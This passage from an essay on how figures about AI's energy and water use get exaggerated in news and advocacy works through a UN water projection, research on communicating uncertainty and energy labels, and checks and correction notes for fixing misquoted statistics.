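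Producers should also date the estimate and set a time to review it, because AI systems change quickly. Ren's warning against applying the GPT-4 figure to current systems came 20 months after the figure appeared. If the original article had noted that the figure described GPT-4 in mid-2024 and would need checking within a year, editors would have had a reason to hesitate.

Evidence from public health suggests that admitting uncertainty helps preserve trust when estimates change. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement about a Covid-19 vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective, and half that it was between 50 and 70% effective. The two groups trusted the speaker equally. They then read that the best research put the figure nearer 40%, and trust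 fell further, by 0.34 standard deviations, among those given the single figure, even though the range had not included 40% either. The announcement with the range also contained other hedges, such as an admission that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, so the range may explain only part of the difference.

Producers may fear that withdrawing a figure will damage their reputation. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, had people read an interview with an invented psychologist who either doubted one of his past studies or insisted that it had no weaknesses. In the first experiment, with 337 people, those who read the self-critical version rated him higher on integrity and benevolence and no lower on expertise. A second experiment suggested that this was mostly because people marked him down for denying any flaw. The study is therefore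 stronger evidence that admitting an error does little harm than that it wins admiration. The team also recruited participants through university mailing lists and science blogs, and these people may forgive a scientist more readily than the public would forgive a technology company.

### Does careful wording get less attention?

Sumner's team expected exaggerated releases to get more coverage but found no clear difference. In the university study, 59% of releases with exaggerated advice led to at least one news story, against 52% of the others, and the gap was also 7 points for the other two kinds of exaggeration. Chance could explain gaps of that size, but an advantage of 20 points or more is also possible. Journal releases with exaggerated advice got less coverage than the others (34% against 53%), while those with exaggerated causal claims got more (66% against 49%). In the randomised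 trial, 55% of releases made the news with or without suggestions to match the wording to the evidence, but the groups' releases were so similar that the trial is weak evidence on whether exaggeration affects coverage.

Caveats don't appear to reduce coverage either. In the trial, releases that contained a caveat got into the news more often than those without one (66% against 52%), perhaps because they described stronger or more interesting studies.

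This evidence covers only whether a news outlet picked up the story, not clicks, shares or short videos, which did much to spread the bottle-of-water claim. Surprising claims probably do better there, and a claim about a tablespoon of water will not spread as far as one about a bottle. Researchers who want attention for a real problem can choose a fact that is both striking and true, such as a developer's request in Newton County, Georgia, for 6 million gallons of water a day from a system that may not have had that much to spare.

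### Silence and selective disclosure

All this advice assumes that someone has a sound figure to publish. For much of AI's footprint, only the companies have such figures, and Luccioni and colleagues argue that withholding them leads to misinformation. Policymakers, investors and journalists need numbers, so when companies don't provide them, outsiders estimate from whatever they can find, and other people repeat the estimates without the caveats. The researchers add that inflated figures damage developers' reputations and make them less willing to disclose anything, which leads to more misinformation.

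They ask developers to measure energy and emissions at each stage of a model's life and to publish the results in papers and in the model card, the document that describes a model to its users. Organisations that buy AI services should require disclosure in their contracts, and governments should do the same for their own purchases. They also want common standards and outside verification, because companies can choose methods that make their figures look better.

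When companies report their carbon emissions, they can currently subtract the clean electricity they buy on paper, wherever it was generated. Luccioni and colleagues would require them to use the emissions of the local grid instead. The electricity for Google's median prompt works out at about 0.08 grams of CO2 before the company's clean power credits are counted, and about 0.02 grams after.

The team suggests that policymakers add AI to existing rules on corporate environmental reporting. Chip makers, data centre operators and AI providers would have to report in more detail, by model, type of use and building. Governments could enforce this by making access to public funding or stock markets depend on compliance. The team answers the objection that disclosure would help competitors by pointing out that food companies also compete and still print their ingredients.

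The claim that inflated figures make companies more secretive is the weakest part of the argument. Joshi describes nearly the opposite happening in summer 2025, when OpenAI, Mistral and Google published per-query figures within about three months. Joshi thinks they had realised it was better to release "a narrative they can control" than to leave the subject to critics. Altman introduced his figures by saying that people are often curious about how much energy a query uses. The best argument for tolerating a vivid figure is that it can apparently force companies to disclose something.

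But the disclosures that followed were poor. News outlets reported Altman's number widely although it came without a method, and Google left out images and video, which Joshi points out it could evidently measure too. Exaggerated figures make poor disclosure easier. Once readers have heard "a bottle of water", almost any real number sounds like good news, so a company can publish a favourable one without anyone asking for the rest. A defensible estimate with a published method puts more pressure on a company, because to dispute it the company has to explain which input is wrong.

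Joshi also objects to per-prompt figures in general, however careful, because they present AI's footprint as a matter of individual choice. Meanwhile, companies are adding chatbots to search engines and office software, which raises the number of prompts, many of which nobody deliberately asked for. A company could answer this objection by publishing its total energy use for AI, the number of prompts and the mean energy per prompt alongside the median.

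### What energy labels do to users

Luccioni and colleagues expect better information to let people choose more efficient models. Klesel and Messer tested this with 365 British adults, who chose between two chatbots with the same invented name, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. Some participants also saw an energy grade from A to G, like the label on a European refrigerator, with F for the five-star model and B for the three-star one. The share choosing the three-star model was 4.7% without the grade and 39.3% with it.

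The researchers describe this as a more than twelvefold rise in the odds. A journalist could easily turn that into "12 times more likely", although the share rose about eightfold. The two percentages are therefore safer to put in an abstract.

Although both chatbots ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini, people who had picked the efficient one were less satisfied (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated its quality lower (5.00 against 5.33). Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people perceived worse answers because they expected them. That is plausible, but participants chose their own chatbot, so those who took the efficient one may have been harder to please. The three stars alone could also have lowered their expectations, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the energy grade.

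People who chose the efficient model did not go on to write more or longer prompts, as they might have if the choice had eased their conscience. But the experiment was too small to detect a modest increase. The task was also brief and unimportant, and someone who needs legal or medical advice may well ignore the efficiency grade.

Klesel and Messer suggest making the smaller model the default or telling users what it does well, such as answering faster. A letter grade avoids some of the problems of a number because people can't multiply it or compare it with a bottle of water. The grade still depends on what the measurement includes and when it was made, so a B awarded in 2026 would mean little two years later unless someone kept the scale up to date.

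## How to check a figure before repeating it

Someone about to put a figure in a paper, talk, policy brief or post can check most of it with the original document and a calculator. Six checks would have caught most of the errors in the bottle-of-water, ten-searches and ransomware figures:

1. Find the first source: the people who did the calculation or asked the survey question. News stories, press releases and other organisations' summaries only lead towards it.
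2. Compare its wording with the version in hand. Look for a changed subject, a missing range or a "could" that has become "will".
3. Check the unit and the time period. The thousandfold error in *Empire of AI* came from cubic metres labelled as litres.
4. Test the size against something known. The 140 Wh email fails this test, because it would occupy a whole server for about 50 seconds.
5. Ask what the authors counted, and for which year.
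6. Count independent sources, not citations.

### A United Nations figure, step by step

In June 2026 several news outlets reported that AI would use 9.3 trillion litres of water a year by 2030, as much as 1.3 billion people need. The claim does not look absurd, and it is attributed to the United Nations.

The first source is *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a report from the United Nations University's water institute in Canada. It gives 9.3 trillion litres as the "water footprint" of the electricity that all the world's data centres may use in 2030, including those that stream films and run online shops. Aczel and colleagues put AI's share of that electricity at about 20% in 2025 and, following other projections, at 40% by 2030. AI would then account for 3.7 trillion litres, or the needs of about 500 million people, so the version that attributes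 all 9.3 trillion litres to AI is 2.5 times too high.

The university's own press release, *UN Scientists* (UNRIC, 2026), had already changed the subject from data centres to AI. Its subheading reads "By 2030, AI's water use will match the needs of 1.3 billion people". Futurism likewise attributed all 9.3 trillion litres to AI. Zawya, a business news site, kept data centres as the subject but wrote that they had "consumed" 4.5 trillion litres in 2025, which many readers will take to mean that the water flowed into the buildings. One expert quoted in the Australian Science Media Centre's *AI to chew through land, water and power by 2030, UN warns* objected to blaming AI alone for the burden of all digital infrastructure. The comparison with 1.3 billion people, though, comes from the UN team, which makes it several times.

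The figure of 9.3 trillion litres of water has the right unit. Divided by the projected electricity, 945 TWh or 945 billion kWh, it gives 9.9 litres per kWh, and the report's other water figures fit the same rate. Checking units does catch two errors at the Australian broadcaster SBS. SBS reported that data centres would generate up to 2.5 tonnes of electronic waste by 2030, about the weight of a large car, but the report's figure is 2.5 million tonnes. SBS also converted 5 trillion US dollars into 77 trillion Australian dollars, when its own exchange rate gives about 7 trillion.

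Testing the size takes one division. Sharing 9.3 trillion litres among 1.3 billion people gives each of them about 7,150 litres a year, or 20 litres a day. Aczel and colleagues state that rate in another example, about a Google data centre in Arizona, and they call it a basic or minimum need. Someone reading "the water of 1.3 billion people" is more likely to think of what their own household uses. The number of people depends entirely on the allowance:

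| Allowance per person per day | Basis | People supplied for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 L | Drinking water only | 12.7 billion |
| 20 L | The UN report's minimum | 1.3 billion |
| 160 L | Residents of Cerrillos, Chile, in 2019 | 160 million |
| 670 L | A heavy user in a rich country such as the United States (243,000 L a year) | 38 million |

SBS used something like the top row when it wrote that the water could supply 8.1 billion people with drinking water for 1.6 years. The arithmetic in all four rows is correct and uses the same volume. The 20-litre version is defensible if the writer includes the word "minimum", but it still suggests that data centres would take water from people in Sub-Saharan Africa. Most of the growth in data centres is in the United States and China, and most of the water evaporates from power plants and reservoirs.

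### What the UN team counted

The 9.3 trillion litres covers only the water used to generate electricity. Aczel and colleagues list direct cooling, the main on-site use, among the impacts they did not quantify. The Nation Thailand's *AI boom could strain global water and power supplies by 2030* wrongly gives server cooling as one of the two main uses of that water. Google's figure of five drops counts cooling but leaves out the water used by power plants.

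Other estimates for 2030 are far lower:

| Source | Litres a year in 2030 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Aczel and colleagues | 9,300 billion | Electricity generation for all data centres |
| Aczel and colleagues, AI only | 3,700 billion | Electricity generation for AI, at a 40% share |
| IEA, as the engineering firm Arup reports it | 1,200 billion | Water consumption of data centres |
| Rystad Energy, without savings | 644 billion | Direct cooling |
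| Rystad Energy, aggressive savings | 388 billion | Direct cooling |

The last two rows come from the consultancy's own summary, *Tech Thirst* (Le and Selvaraju). Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, specifies that the figures are for direct cooling. Adding cooling would therefore raise the UN total by only 4 to 7%.

The rate of 9.9 litres per kWh matters much more. It is a world average, and Li and colleagues' rate for US power plants is 3.1 litres. Aczel and colleagues themselves put the water footprint of electricity in the United States and three other places at 43 to 66% below the world average. IEA's *Energy demand from AI* implies that the United States will use about 425 of the 945 TWh. Applying these lower rates to the US share alone would cut the total to between 6.5 and 7.5 trillion litres, before any adjustment for China or other countries. The UN team also uses the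 same rate for 2030 as for GPT-4's training, so its projection assumes that power generation will need as much water per kWh as it does now.

Counting only independent sources shortens the list considerably. The news stories all trace back to one report, and its 945 TWh is the IEA's Base Case, to which the IEA attaches "substantial uncertainty". The IEA's cases for 2035 range from about 700 to more than 1,700 TWh. A brief that cites both the UN and the IEA for the electricity figure has only one source for it. For the water, carbon and land rates, Aczel and colleagues cite six earlier publications, and Kaveh Madani, who directs the institute and co-wrote the report, is an author of all six. The rates may still be right, but the report offers no outside confirmation of them.

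The IEA's water estimate belongs to the same Base Case, so it presumably assumes the same amount of electricity, which implies only about 1.3 litres per kWh. The eightfold gap between the two totals must come from the litres assumed per kWh or from what each team counted. Arup's sentence is a second-hand report, so anyone who prefers the IEA's lower figure should read the IEA's own explanation before citing it.

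A version of the UN claim that survives all six checks is:

"Generating electricity for the world's data centres could use about 9 trillion litres of water in 2030, roughly 40% of it for AI, if each kWh takes as much water as the world average."

### The 29 millilitres

Free Press Journal's *AI Could Use Water Equal To 1.3 Billion People By 2030*, which draws on the same report, says a text prompt to a model like ChatGPT uses about 29 mL of water, or two tablespoons. In the report, 29 mL is the water used to generate one image, which Aczel and colleagues estimate takes 2.9 Wh of electricity. They assume 0.42 Wh for a text prompt, which comes to about 4 mL at the same rate.

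A reader could have caught this without opening the report. The newspaper adds that 2.5 billion prompts a day use roughly 3.8 billion litres a year:

- 3.8 billion litres ÷ (2.5 billion × 365 prompts) = 4.2 mL per prompt
- 29 mL × 2.5 billion × 365 = 26 billion litres a year

The two numbers in the article can't both be right, and only the yearly total matches the report. Even the 4 mL figure depends on the world-average rate. At the US rate it would be about 1.3 mL, close to the 1 mL that Google's measurement implies once power plants are included.

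The energy per image, 2.9 Wh, also happens to equal de Vries's old estimate for a ChatGPT query, which makes the two easy to confuse. The report also uses de Vries's ratio. Aczel and colleagues calculate that if every web search became an AI search using 3 Wh, "ten times the energy of a conventional search", the searches would use 15 TWh a year. They take the 0.3 Wh for a conventional search from Google's 2009 blog post. In the next paragraph they cite recent estimates of 0.05 to 0.3 Wh for an ordinary AI query, so the 15 TWh figure should be repeated only with the assumptions behind it. Each figure in a source needs its own check, because a source can be sound on one and weak on another.

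### Figures that suit the person citing them

People tend to skip these checks when a figure helps their case. Someone who worries that advanced AI could end in catastrophe may have no special interest in water, but may repeat a UN figure on AI's water use because it supports slowing the industry down. An error of a factor of 2.5 can seem trivial beside that danger. But a reader who catches it has a reason to doubt the extinction survey cited alongside the water figure, even if the survey is quoted correctly.

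People who think the fears are overblown can misuse figures too. They could answer the 9.3 trillion litres with 388 billion from Rystad, a respectable consultancy. That figure is 24 times smaller, but it covers only cooling, in the scenario with the most water saving. Or they could say the UN figure is eight times too high because the IEA's is lower, without checking what the IEA counted. Even careful people can make this kind of mistake, as Masley apparently did when recalling Hao's error on a podcast.

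One way to check a figure you like as strictly as one you dislike is to imagine that the other side had published it using the same method. Critics who faulted Google for leaving out power plants should ask whether the UN report was also wrong to leave out cooling. Defenders of the industry who object to the UN's world-average water rate should ask whether they would have objected to an average that made AI look better. It also helps to show the figure to a colleague who disagrees with you, since they will want to find a flaw.

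### Do reminders to be accurate help?

Pennycook and Rand have studied the accuracy prompt, an intervention against false news in which people rate the accuracy of a single neutral headline before deciding which headlines they would share. The idea is that people often share false claims because they aren't thinking about accuracy at that moment. If people mostly shared falsehoods knowingly, a reminder would do nothing. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, a review of this work, reports a series of experiments in which the prompt made people more selective, which supports the inattention account.

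Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled 20 experiments, with 26,863 participants, on prompts that get people to think about accuracy. The prompts cut people's intentions to share false headlines by 10% relative to the control group. If 40 people in 100 would have shared a false headline, about 36 would do so after a prompt. The effect was similar for headlines about politics and Covid-19. Pennycook and Rand included every relevant experiment whatever its result, which guards against picking only the successes, but all 20 came from their own group.

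In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, an outside team (Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, 2021) repeated one of the Covid-19 experiments under a preregistered plan and found a smaller effect. The first 701 participants showed no significant effect (p = .67). The team then added 882 more, as the plan allowed, and the combined data showed a small one. The gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines was 0.14 standard deviations with the prompt and 0.10 without it. The p-value of .017 overstates the strength of this evidence because it does not correct for the earlier failed test.

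So the prompts probably work, but weakly, and these studies measured only what people said they would share. Roozenbeek and colleagues also found that the prompt mainly reduced sharing of headlines that people already perceived as less accurate. A figure from a UN report that a reader has seen in four newspapers doesn't look inaccurate. A reminder would probably not have stopped anyone from repeating the 9.3 trillion litres as AI's own water use, whereas opening the report would have. The experiments tested only reminders, so they can't show whether training people in a procedure like the six checks would work better. Such training would be worth testing on people who write briefs and papers, by giving them a story with a flawed figure and counting how many repeat the flaw.

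### Correcting one's own repetition

Most people who write about AI have probably repeated a bad figure, because nobody checks everything. They are well placed to correct it, since corrections tend to work better when they come from the person who made the claim.

The correction should go where the claim went. On social media, that means a reply or edit on the old post, for people who find it later, and a new post, because few people go back to old ones. After a talk, the organisers can add a note beneath the recording and email attendees. For a policy brief, the author should write directly to the officials who received it, as one of them may already have copied the figure into a speech or draft bill.

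The note needs the old claim, the right one, the reason for the change and whatever is left of the argument. For example:

"In my June talk I said AI would use as much water as 1.3 billion people by 2030. That UN figure is for all data centres and counts water used to generate their electricity. AI's share would be about 40%. I should also have said that the comparison uses a minimum of 20 litres per person a day. My point about local shortages doesn't depend on this figure."

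A correction note should say whether the argument depended on the figure, because readers can't tell from a corrected number whether the conclusion has changed.

Old figures are most likely to survive in slides, because people copy slides from one talk to the next. The author should search their files for the number ("9.3 trillion", "1.3 billion"), correct the master copy and replace any version online, adding a dated note of the change. Without that note, anyone who quoted the old slide can't see why their figure differs. Keeping the source, year and boundary in the notes under each figure also saves trouble later.

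If a result or recommendation in a published paper depends on a wrong figure, the author should ask the journal for a formal correction. If the figure appears only in a passing remark in the introduction, a note on the author's own page is usually enough, along with a new version of the preprint if there is one. In either case the author should stop citing the paper for that figure and tell anyone who has relied on it. A note that a document is "being updated", like the one MIT Sloan left in place of its ransomware paper, is only a stopgap, because readers need to know which number to stop using.

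An error is worth a public correction if it could change what someone concludes or decides. Aczel and colleagues give 4.5 trillion litres for 2025 where their own rate implies 4.4, a difference that would not change anyone's decision. Giving a text prompt's water use as 29 mL instead of 4 mL makes it seven times too high, which could mislead someone comparing chatbots with other uses of water.
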